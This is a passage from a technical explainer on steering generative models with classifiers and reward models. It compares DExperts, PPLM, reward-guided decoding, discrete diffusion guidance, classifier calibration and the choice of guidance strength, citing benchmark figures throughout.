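The program adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits to the base model's logits, much as classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference between two predictions. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had. In their example, a toxic model is more likely to continue "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" with "her" than with "his". Neither word is offensive,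 so a list of banned words would not prevent this.

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large, so an absurd token could be chosen because the anti-expert assigns it an even lower probability than the expert does. Liu and colleagues therefore discard tokens with low probability under the base model before they apply the ratio.

The exponent $\alpha$ has a different effect from $s$. If the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of texts that meet and break the condition, their ratio would, by Bayes' rule, be proportional to the odds of the forecast, $p/(1-p)$, rather than to the forecast itself. The forecasts 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the table above correspond to odds of 9, 1 and 0.11. At $\alpha = 1$ the guided probabilities would be 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01, a stronger push than $s = 2$ gives. Knowing a strength that works in one system is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

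### PPLM: gradients on the activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, do use gradients. A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read, and the text so far affects later tokens only through them. They are continuous, so a gradient can change them. For each new token, the program works as follows:

1. Run the base model on the text so far, and run the classifier on the model's internal representation of it.
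2. Backpropagate the classifier's log-probability to the stored keys and values, and shift them in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat the shift, 3 to 10 times in all.
4. Run the base model with the altered keys and values, and sample the next token from its new prediction.

Guidance from the classifier alone soon produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier. To prevent this, Dathathri and colleagues penalize shifts in the model's predictions away from the unmodified ones and sample from a weighted geometric mean of the original and modified distributions.

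The classifier can be as small as a list of relevant words for a topic, which needs no training, or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters for sentiment. Generation is slow, however. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT2-XL, about 50 times as long as the unguided model. The method also requires access to the base model's internals. According to Yang and Klein, it improves the attribute only for the next token, without considering how the text will continue.

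| System | What the user trains | Access to the base model | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A small classifier, on beginnings of labelled texts | Logits | The classifier, on up to 200 candidates |
| GeDi | One language model that takes a label | Logits | Two forward passes of that model |
| DExperts | An expert and an anti-expert | Logits; the top 100 were enough to steer GPT-3 | One forward pass of each |
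| PPLM | A single layer, or nothing | Activations and gradients | 3 to 10 rounds of forward and backward passes |

The scores in the original papers are not reliable for choosing among these systems. Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested twelve systems on equal terms, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. Most results were worse than first reported.

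### Reward models during decoding

Much of the later work replaces the yes-or-no classifier with the numerical score of a reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule for a prompt $x$ and a partial response $y_{1:t}$:

$$\text{guided probability} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\exp\big(w\, r(x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, $r$ is the reward and $w$ is the strength. If the reward is the logarithm of a forecast, the exponential equals the forecast raised to the power $w$, which gives the FUDGE rule again.

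A standard reward model learns only from complete responses. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that such a model's scores for partial responses can be arbitrary, and that it needs a separate call for every candidate token. Autoregressive reward models address both problems. *UniARM* (2026) describes them as language models whose reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities they give its tokens. One pass then scores the whole vocabulary, much as it does with the expert in DExperts. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach still requires training a dedicated model.

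*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proves that a reward model trained by comparing prefixes (the beginnings of responses) may score a prefix of the best possible response below some other prefix. This is a problem for a program that searches for the single best response. It matters less for guidance that samples, because the forecast in Bayes' rule is an average over all the ways the text might continue, so a prefix that can lead to one excellent response and many poor ones should get a low forecast.

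Other methods score larger pieces of text. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a good response can get a low score just because it breaks off in the middle of a word. Its method samples several continuations, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, score only finished responses. They add random noise to the vector that enters the model's last layer, generate a batch of complete responses, and move the centre of the noise towards the values that earned high rewards. This avoids forecasting, but every adjustment requires a new batch of full responses. An earlier method, RE-Control, adjusts the same vector by following the gradient of a trained forecaster. Collecting the forecaster's training data took 349,000 prompts.

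Reward gradients are also being used again to guide token-by-token models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses them to pick a few "nudging" tokens, which it inserts only where the base model is uncertain.

### Diffusion on discrete data

Diffusion models can also generate sequences, including DNA, proteins and text. Training adds noise by replacing tokens with random ones or with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. A noise-aware classifier learns to classify partly masked sequences.

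A guided step needs the classifier's probability for every sequence the step could lead to. If each of $D$ positions can take $S$ values, and all can change at once, there are $S^D$ such sequences. A protein of 100 amino acids, each of 20 types, has about $10^{130}$. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) likewise notes that in text, the probabilities for a single token are easy to normalise by summing over the vocabulary, but those for a whole sequence require additional methods.

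Nisonoff and colleagues solve this by letting time run continuously. A sequence stays as it is for a random time, then jumps to another sequence. Because the noise affects each position independently, the chance that two positions change at the same instant is zero, so every jump changes exactly one token. That leaves $D(S-1)+1$ possibilities, counting the one of staying put, or 1,901 for the protein. For each possible jump from $x$ to $\tilde x$, the base model supplies a rate $R_t(x, \tilde x)$, which says how readily it happens at time $t$. Guidance multiplies the rate by the classifier's probability after the jump divided by its probability before:

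$$R_t^{(s)}(x, \tilde x \mid y) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid \tilde x, t)}{p(y \mid x, t)}\right]^{s} R_t(x, \tilde x)$$

If a jump would raise the classifier's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the jump's rate doubles at $s=1$ and quadruples at $s=2$. If the probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, the rate halves at $s=1$. The next-token rule uses the same ratio, but here the denominator can't be omitted, because rates also determine how soon a jump happens.

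The exact method still needs 1,901 classifier calls per sampling step for the protein. For a text of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the count could reach 6.4 million. A Taylor approximation reduces this to one forward and one backward pass. The sequence enters the classifier as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 marking the token at each position. The network can compute with any numbers in that table, so it has a gradient:

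$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \tilde x, t)}{p(y \mid x, t)} \approx (\tilde x - x)^\top \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x, t)$$

For a change of one token, the right-hand side is the gradient's entry for the new token minus its entry for the old one. If these entries are 1.2 and 0.5, the estimated ratio is $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. The gradient can therefore estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once, even though a token can't be changed by a small amount.

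This straight-line approximation is less reliable than the one in image guidance, because using more steps makes each change to an image smaller but doesn't make the change from one token to another any smaller. Nisonoff and colleagues compared the approximation with exact guidance in all their experiments and found that it produced samples of the same quality in most cases. They also derived a version without a classifier, which multiplies the conditional rate to the power $s$ by the unconditional rate to the power $1-s$.

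Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid noise-aware training in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*. At each step, the base model already predicts the clean token for every position. They sample complete sequences from these predictions, score them with an ordinary reward function, and use the average score as the reward forecast. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 50 steadily reduced the forecast error. However, each position is sampled independently, so a sequence may combine tokens that do not belong together. Dou and colleagues apply the resulting gradient to the predicted logits without passing it back through the base model. On a DNA model, they found that the backward pass was numerically unstable and amplified some directions tens of thousands of times more than others.

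### Diffusion language models

LLaDA and Dream, two open diffusion language models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, start from a row of masks and fill in a few tokens at each step. To guide such a model with a reward, a program fills in the remaining masks to make a rough draft, scores it, and uses the gradient of the score to adjust the logits at every masked position. But the draft consists of sampled tokens, and a gradient can't pass through sampling.

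*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways around this. One feeds the reward model an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a correct gradient, but the reward model wasn't trained on such mixtures, and an average of "hot" and "cold" may not be a meaningful input. The other, the straight-through estimator, scores a real sampled token but computes the gradient as if the average had been the input. This gives a reliable score but a slightly wrong gradient. Both errors grow with the language model's uncertainty at that position.

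Their method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs:

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{average}} + w\,e_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad w = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and $\log K$ is the maximum entropy for $K$ tokens. When the entropy is low, the average is close to a real embedding and gets most of the weight, which shifts to the sampled token as the entropy rises.

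On prompts from the test set Reward-Bench-2, at a sampling temperature of 0.7, the best of four responses from Dream alone scored 2.99 on the reward model. The best of four scored 3.91 with EntRGi and 3.95 with plain averaging. A separate judge model, which had no part in the steering, scored the three methods 4.15, 4.25 and 4.22 respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from using gradients at all, and the improvement in the judge's scores was modest. With more than four gradient updates per step, the judge's scores collapsed, which Tejaswi and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation, or proxy gaming.

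Guidance also slows these models down. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) reports that one reward gradient can be reused for several tokens with little loss, but the base model's predictions must be updated after each token. Tokens chosen at the same time may clash, and in a test on pairs of such tokens, guidance raised the average number of clashes per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47. The paper's method was up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time, with similar reward scores.

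Classifier-free guidance also exists for diffusion language models. Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, describe two versions that amplify the difference between the model's normal prediction and a deliberately weakened one. One version weakens the prediction by masking the prompt, and the other by masking tokens the model predicted with low confidence. Both need two passes through the model at each step. Jeon and Ham also question what the weakened prediction means, because a diffusion language model treats a mask as a gap to fill, whereas an image model treats a blank caption as "no condition". On ARC, a set of science questions, the prompt-masking version lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 43.3 to 42.4 percent. Jeon and Ham's own method strengthens the parts of the network that attend to distant text, and needs only one pass. *How to Guide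 Your Language Flow* (2026) avoids the second pass by training a small network on the model's hidden states.

### Forecasting a text from its beginning

Nearly all these methods depend on a forecast about text that has not been written yet. Guidance changes the base model's probabilities only when the forecasts differ between candidates, and early in a text the true differences are often small. If two candidates have true forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49 and the classifier's typical error is 0.05, its ranking of them is little better than chance. Increasing the guidance strength amplifies this error along with the true difference.

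Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how well standard reward models forecast the quality of a response from its first half. Each model scored the first halves of two responses and was right if it gave the higher score to the one that people preferred in full. Seven standard models were right 48 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50, compared with 84 to 94 percent on complete responses. Nikulkov then added two penalties to the training, one for intermediate scores that differ from the final score and one for sudden changes in score between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy on half-responses rose to between 58 and 89 percent, with the best results for the largest models, and accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. Much of the weakness therefore comes from training that ignores partial texts.

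*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable results. On 50 prompts, the correlation between a standard reward model's partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. These figures are compatible with Nikulkov's. Some prompts lead to low scores whatever the response, which produces a correlation across prompts without helping the model choose between two candidates for the same prompt. Much of the response may also be fixed by the third block.

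A forecast also depends on what will produce the rest of the text. Yang and Klein trained their couplet classifiers on text from the model they were steering, so the classifiers forecast how that model would continue. A GeDi model trained on film reviews in effect forecasts how a film review with the same beginning would turn out, which may differ from how the steered model would continue. Comparing the probabilities under opposing labels removes some of this mismatch, but not all of it.

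Better training can't remove the uncertainty. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) argues from information theory that a partly masked text can't contain more information about the final reward than about the final text. When almost everything is masked, it contains very little about either. Tokens chosen at this stage usually stay, because a standard diffusion language model, like a token-by-token one, doesn't revise a token after filling it in. Some recent methods mask uncertain tokens again so that the model can predict them again.

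A program can also draft a continuation and judge the extended text. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) describes one such method, NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding, which extends each candidate token with the base model's most likely continuation and scores the result. This method needs only an ordinary classifier of complete texts. However, it must draft a continuation for every candidate at every position, and each score depends on a single guess about how the text will continue.

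## Training a classifier whose gradients can be trusted

Each guided step in a diffusion model uses the classifier's gradient with respect to the image, which is not measured in ordinary classifier training. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a classifier can have a very low loss and still push pixels in the wrong direction.

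Suppose the true log-probability of the condition rises with a slope of 5 as one pixel gets brighter. The trained classifier has learned this slope plus a small ripple, $0.01\sin(1000x)$, where $x$ is the pixel value. The ripple changes the probability by at most about 1 percent of its value, so a probability of 0.600 stays between 0.594 and 0.606, and hardly any labels change. But the ripple's slope is $10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −10 to 10. The classifier's gradient therefore ranges from −5 to 15 and has the wrong sign for a third of pixel values. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the ripple completes a full cycle between two neighbouring brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so testing on ordinary pictures would not reveal it.

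### When good labels give bad gradients

Sahu and colleagues prove that this can happen for almost any data in which some labels are uncertain. They compare two errors. The first is the conditional KL divergence, which measures how far the classifier's label probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over noisy images. Cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a constant, the uncertainty that even a perfect classifier would have, so training lowers both. The second is the guidance error, the mean squared distance between the classifier's gradient and the true gradient.

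Their counterexample multiplies the true probability by $1+\delta\sin(nx_1)$ wherever the label is not close to certain, and adjusts the other labels so that the total stays at 1. The divergence is at most proportional to $\delta$. The gradient changes by

$$\frac{n\delta\cos(nx_1)}{1+\delta\sin(nx_1)}$$

so its error depends on the product $n\delta$. If $\delta = 1/n$, the divergence shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, while the guidance error stays roughly constant. If $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still shrinks to zero, but the guidance error grows in proportion to $n$.

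A simulation in 50 dimensions confirmed both cases. With $\delta = 1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cut the divergence from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, yet the guidance error stayed near 0.343. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300. The counterexample rules out a guarantee based on the training loss alone, but it relies on a sine wave that practical classifiers don't include, so it doesn't show how rough real networks are.

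The same paper has a positive result for smooth classifiers. Adding noise to the data blurs it, so the true label probabilities for noisy images are smooth, and Sahu and colleagues derive limits on their gradients and curvature. If a classifier respects the same limits and its conditional KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{guidance error} \lesssim \frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2\,p(y)}$$

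Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $p(y)$ is the frequency of the label. The guidance error sums the squared errors of $d$ entries, so the factor $d$ is less of a concern than it looks. The square on $\varepsilon$ matters more, because halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. A second proof gives an example in which the guidance error shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so no better general rate is possible.

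The bound is loosest for rare conditions and for the last, nearly clean steps. All else equal, it is 100 times looser for a label that applies to one image in a thousand than for one that applies to one in ten. The theorem also requires the divergence to be below $p(y)^2/2$, which is 0.005 for the common label and 0.0000005 for the rare one. A user can't easily check whether the divergence is that small, because the training loss includes the unknown constant. A high guidance strength $s$ also raises the paper's bound on the final sampling error, which multiplies the guidance error by $s^2$.

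Sahu and colleagues warn that typical deep classifiers may not meet these conditions. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with two noise-aware classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied between layers. One used smooth functions (GELU and tanh), and the other used functions with sharp corners (ReLU and Hardtanh). Their accuracies on noisy digits were nearly the same (86.7 and 86.1 percent), as were their losses (0.4013 and 0.4018). But the smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and curvature, and a separate classifier recognised the requested digit in more of the images that the smooth one had guided. One pair of networks on an easy dataset is weak evidence about large image models. Still, choosing smooth activation functions has almost no drawbacks, and I see no reason for a guidance classifier to avoid them.

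Most guided decoding for text avoids this problem because it uses no gradients. A 1 percent error in each forecast changes the ratio between two candidates by at most about 2 percent. Methods that do use gradients, such as PPLM and the Taylor approximation for discrete diffusion, still have the problem.

### Noisy inputs or predicted clean images

Someone who wants to guide an image model can train a noise-aware classifier or use an ordinary one. A noise-aware classifier learns from labelled images with random amounts of noise added, and also receives the noise level as an input. Training it takes extra work, and it may not suit a base model that uses a different noising process.

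A classifier trained on clean images is often already available, but it performs poorly on noisy ones, so the program gives it the base model's current estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0$, instead. This estimate is close to a real picture at low noise, but at high noise it is a blur, because it averages all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. The classifier was not trained on such blurs. Even if it gave sensible outputs for them, its output on the average image would differ from its average output over the possible images, which is what the guided step needs.

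Even a noise-aware classifier has little left to classify at high noise. Sahu and colleagues show that the length of the true gradient can't exceed $2\lambda R/\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the clean image, $R$ is the greatest length of a clean image as a vector, and $\sigma^2 = 1 - \lambda^2$ is the noise variance. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the limit is $1.33R$. When $\lambda$ is 0.01, it is $0.02R$, about 67 times smaller. A classifier error that would hardly matter later in sampling can therefore determine the direction of an early step, when noise is high.

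*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* shows how little class information survives when heavy noise is added to a photograph. It trained simple classifiers on the activations of a diffusion model for CIFAR-10. When the inputs were labelled photographs with heavy noise added, the classifiers did barely better than chance. When the inputs were equally noisy images from the middle of a generation run, they could partly predict the class of the finished picture. The difference makes sense because the sampler had no randomness after the initial noise, so each noisy image led to exactly one finished picture, whereas a heavily noised photograph could have come from many originals.

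In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, guidance with the noise-aware classifier produced the requested class 86.0 percent of the time. The best method using an ordinary classifier reached 77.1 percent when it repeated each guided step four times, and 52.0 percent with a single pass per step. Generating 16 images took 6.9 seconds with the noise-aware classifier and 101.7 seconds with the four-pass method.

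*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) reports much better results for ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues that guides with an ordinary classifier reached an FID of 2.37 (lower is better), against 2.97 for the noise-aware classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol. The base model is probably part of the reason. In the paper's sampling procedure, the base model also receives the class label, so the classifier only has to refine an image that is already of roughly the right kind. The CIFAR-10 model received no label, so the classifier had to do all the steering. The CIFAR-10 comparison, which favours training on noisy inputs, is therefore more relevant for a condition that the base model has never learned.

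Another option is to train the classifier on the blurred estimates themselves. In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) add a random amount of noise to each training image, remove it with a single step of a diffusion model, and keep the original label. At high noise, that label can be wrong, and some of their denoised images of dogs look like buildings. They argue that this does little harm, because images that have lost their class also look poor, and the classifier learns to be less confident about poor images. Denoising in many steps would instead produce a sharp picture of a building still labelled "dog", and its quality would give no sign of the error. The training barely changed a standard classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs (76.15 to 75.95 percent) and raised its accuracy on badly corrupted ones from 17.87 to 20.87 percent. They also report that an extension of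 the technique for guidance improves both the gradients and the generated images.

### Overconfidence and vanishing gradients

A classifier computes a logit $f_i$ for each class $i$, which softmax turns into a probability $p_i$. The gradient that guidance uses is

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla f_y - \sum_i p_i \nabla f_i$$

If the classifier is certain of the requested class, then $p_y = 1$, the sum equals $\nabla f_y$, and the gradient is zero. With two classes, the gradient is $1-p_y$ times the gradient of the difference between their logits. If that difference has a slope of 10, the guidance slope is 5 when $p_y = 0.5$ but only 0.1 when $p_y = 0.99$.

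Weak guidance is appropriate when the classifier's confidence is justified, since an image that almost certainly meets the condition needs no more steering. But if the classifier becomes certain too early, the rest of the sampling process runs almost without guidance. Javid and colleagues found that, in the quarter of their samples where the classifier was most confident, it was nearly certain for most of the sampling process, even while the images lacked fine detail.

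The remedy is calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 percent really belong to the class. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were correct. Javid and colleagues fine-tuned a noise-aware classifier with an extra penalty based on this measure:

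$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{(\hat p_i - a_i)^2 + \beta}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for image $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is a small number that keeps the penalty smooth. The paper's formula also sorts the images into bins, but this has no effect because each image adds its own term to the total.

That makes the penalty a doubtful measure of calibration. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 percent of a group of images. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for a confidence of 0.8, but only 0.2 for a confidence of 1, so the penalty favours overconfidence. A larger $\beta$ makes it behave more like a squared error, which favours 0.8. In the experiment, FID fell from 6.15 to 5.94, about 3 percent, but better calibration may not have been the cause.

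Other remedies keep the same classifier but change the quantity whose gradient the sampler follows. Ma and colleagues multiply the logits in the formula by two different factors, $\tau_1$ for the requested class and $\tau_2$ inside the sum. When the classifier is certain, the gradient becomes $(\tau_1-\tau_2)\nabla f_y$, which is zero only if the factors are equal. Javid and colleagues add a penalty for predictions that differ from a deliberately vague target. With 1,000 classes, this target gives the requested class a probability of about 10 percent and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. One version of the penalty pushes towards the requested class while its probability is below that 10 percent and against further confidence above it.

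| Classifier | Method of Ma and colleagues, FID | With the best penalty, FID |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-101 | 2.19 | 2.13 |

The improvements are about 4 and 3 percent. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-101 helped more than either penalty. These scores come from 50,000 images per method, while the 6.15 and 5.94 above come from 10,000. FID depends heavily on the number of images (the 2.37 in the table becomes 5.34 with 10,000), so only scores from the same number of images are comparable. None of these scores measures the share of images that meet the condition. The study provides good evidence that gradients vanish, but weaker evidence that its remedies get more images to meet the condition.

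### Where the labels come from

The quality of a guidance classifier is limited by its labeled training data. Public datasets cover a few popular conditions, such as toxicity and sentiment, and their texts may differ from those the base model writes. Ashok and Póczos give the example of sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews and then used on chat or news. Class proportions can also differ between training and deployment. In the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which most work on toxicity uses, less than 15 percent of the training examples are toxic, while a model deployed in a hostile setting might produce a much higher share of toxic text.

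Their solution is to label the base model's own outputs:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive.
2. Generate several outputs for each prompt with the model to be steered.
3. Describe the condition in plain language to a capable language model, with a few worked examples if available, and ask whether each output meets it.
4. Train a classifier on the outputs and these labels.

The experiments used up to 10,000 prompts per task, with three continuations for each. GPT-3.5 supplied true-or-false labels for training a smaller language model, RoBERTa-large. This procedure lets researchers try conditions for which no dataset exists, such as being understandable to a five-year-old. It also deals with a problem in guided decoding, where a classifier has to predict how one particular model will continue a text.

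The classifier learns the labelling model's mistakes, and guidance then favours outputs that score well because of them. Checking a few hundred labels by hand takes little effort and helps catch these mistakes. Positive examples of rare conditions are harder to collect. If the base model meets a condition once in a thousand outputs, 30,000 outputs contain only about 30 positive examples. The user can get more by prompting for them, although prompted examples may differ from the ones that guidance would produce.

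Nisonoff and colleagues used similar methods for biological sequences, with a predictor trained on clean data supplying the labels. In their DNA experiments, the noise-aware classifier's predictions at first differed from those of the clean classifier. The team generated a million sequences with the unguided base model, compared with 104,000 in the original dataset, labelled them with the clean classifier, and trained the noise-aware classifier on them. A base model can supply as many training examples as the user has the resources to generate, and these examples come from the same distribution that the noise-aware classifier has to make predictions about.

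For proteins, where the condition was that a protein be at least as stable as its natural version, Nisonoff and colleagues added a second round of training. After the first round, the noise-aware classifier again disagreed strongly with the clean stability predictor. They then generated 1,000 sequences with guidance at a strength of only 0.1, labelled them with the clean predictor, added them to the training data and trained the classifier for another 30 epochs (passes through the data). Guided sequences are useful because they come from regions that the original data covers poorly. But they also meet the condition more often than unguided ones, so a classifier trained on too many of them will overestimate how often the base model meets it without guidance. Using a low guidance strength should keep this bias small.

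Nisonoff and colleagues found the second round helpful, but they do not report satisfaction rates with and without it. The clean predictor that supplied the labels also scored the stability of the final proteins, so its errors would not show up in the results. On one of the eight proteins, approximate guidance did better than exact guidance. They suspect that the noise-aware classifier was badly calibrated there, since exact guidance follows a faulty classifier more closely. They consider the best way to train a guidance classifier an open question.

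### Guidance without gradients

If gradients are the weak point, another option is to use only the classifier's predictions. Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, run an ordinary classifier on the estimated clean image. If the requested class has a high enough probability, they do nothing. Otherwise, they pick the most probable wrong class, run the base model once with each of the two labels, and push the result away from the wrong one:

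$$\hat D = \omega\,D(x_t, \text{requested}) - (\omega - 1)\,D(x_t, \text{wrong})$$

$D$ is the base model's prediction, and the weight $\omega$ increases as the probability of the requested class falls. With their usual settings, $\omega$ is 1.8 just below the threshold. The ripple from the start of this section would change $\omega$ by about 0.01, whereas it changed the gradient by up to 10.

On ImageNet, a classifier assigned 90.0 percent of a small base model's images to the requested class without guidance, 94.9 percent with classifier-free guidance and 95.4 percent with this method. The method works only for conditions the base model already supports, because the model needs a label for both classes. Shenoy and colleagues used the same classifier to guide and evaluate their bird pictures, so those results provide little evidence about precision.

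The gradient-free method in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* can handle new conditions. On four ImageNet classes, preparation took 25 minutes, and the method was faster than the leading gradient method, including preparation, after about 22 images. On bird species, most of them absent from the base model's training data, it generated the correct species only 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the gradient method. Avoiding gradients removes one source of error, but the method still depends on the base model's ability to generate the requested species.

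### Checks before deployment

A good first step is to measure accuracy and calibration separately at each noise level or, for text, at several prefix lengths. An overall average can hide that a classifier is excellent on nearly finished outputs but useless on earlier ones.

Developers can then test the classifier's forecasts by stopping the unguided sampler partway, recording the classifier's probability that the finished output will meet the condition, and letting the base model finish. A person or a classifier trained on clean data judges the result. Among outputs with a forecast near 0.3, about 30 percent should meet the condition. Guidance depends on the accuracy of these forecasts, which accuracy on a public dataset doesn't measure.

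For methods that use gradients, one test is to move a noisy image along the gradient by about as much as the sampler would and check whether the log-probability rises as predicted. In the ripple example, a gradient of 15 predicts that a move of 0.2 will raise the log-probability by 3, but the actual rise is about 1. Where the gradient is −5, moving the pixel down by 0.2 should raise the log-probability by 1, but lowers it by about 1. The test doesn't require knowing the true gradient. It can't detect a classifier that is smooth but wrong, so the comparison with outcomes comes first.

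A trial run with guidance should record the classifier's confidence and gradient size at every step. If the confidence is near 1 by the halfway point but an independent judge rejects many of the finished outputs, the classifier is overconfident, and raising the guidance strength will do little to help.

The last step is to measure how often the outputs satisfy each condition and combination of conditions, using a judge that neither steered the model nor supplied the labels. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 97 percent of the blond people are women, so a direction learned for "blond" can also capture "female". On that dataset, the method in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* produced the requested combination 80.1 percent of the time for blond women and 68.4 percent for blond men, compared with 72.7 and 46.7 percent for the leading gradient method.

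## Choosing the guidance strength

Once the classifier is ready, the user has to decide how much influence to give it. In theory, the guidance strength $s$ has an exact meaning: the sampler should draw from the tilted distribution,

$$p_s(x) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$$

At guidance strength $s=0$, the guided distribution is the base model's distribution, and at $s=1$ it is $p(x \mid y)$. Higher values favour the outputs the classifier is most confident about.

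Suppose a base model has only two possible outputs. It produces the unwanted one 90 percent of the time and the wanted one 10 percent of the time. The classifier gives the unwanted output a probability of 0.2 and the wanted output a probability of 0.8.

| $s$ | Weight of unwanted output | Weight of wanted output | Share of wanted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 31% |
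| 2 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.0072 | 0.0512 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0328 | 99% |

Each unit of $s$ multiplies the odds of the wanted output by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the satisfaction rate rises from 26 percent without guidance to 38 percent at $s=1$ and 73 percent at $s=3$. The rate cannot exceed 80 percent, because the wanted output meets the condition only 80 percent of the time. Raising $s$ from 3 to 5 adds about 7 points and almost eliminates the other output.

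The tilted distribution also stays as close to the base model as possible for a given average log-probability from the classifier, which is a reason to prefer it over other distributions that favour the wanted output. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same target as the distribution that maximises the average reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the base model. If the reward is $\log p(y \mid x)$, then $\alpha = 1/s$.

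### The ImageNet experiment of 2021

Dhariwal and Nichol first tried $s=1$ on a model trained without class labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50 percent for the requested class, but they did not look like that class. Larger strengths fixed this and raised the classifier's probability to nearly 100 percent.

With perfect networks, $s=1$ would have produced ordinary pictures of the requested class. The failure therefore points to errors in the base model, the classifier or the sampling steps, which a larger $s$ partly offset. It is also early evidence that the guiding classifier should not be used to evaluate the samples.

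They then compared strengths on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, with and without class labels in the base model:

| Base model | $s$ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
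| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Here, precision means fidelity and recall means variety, as is usual in image research. The Inception Score is high when a standard image classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the pictures cover many classes. It does not measure variety within a class.

For the unconditional model, $s=1$ was worse than no guidance on every measure except recall. At $s=10$ its FID came close to that of the unguided conditional model, but recall fell to 0.44. For the conditional model, FID was best at $s=1$, while precision and the Inception Score were still rising at $s=10$. The best strength depends on the measure used, because FID penalises lost variety and the Inception Score mostly does not. The table does not include a satisfaction rate.

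Later image models have much lower FIDs but show the same pattern. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, FID is still best at low guidance strengths, while the Inception Score keeps rising as strength increases. Very high strengths push pixel values to their limits.

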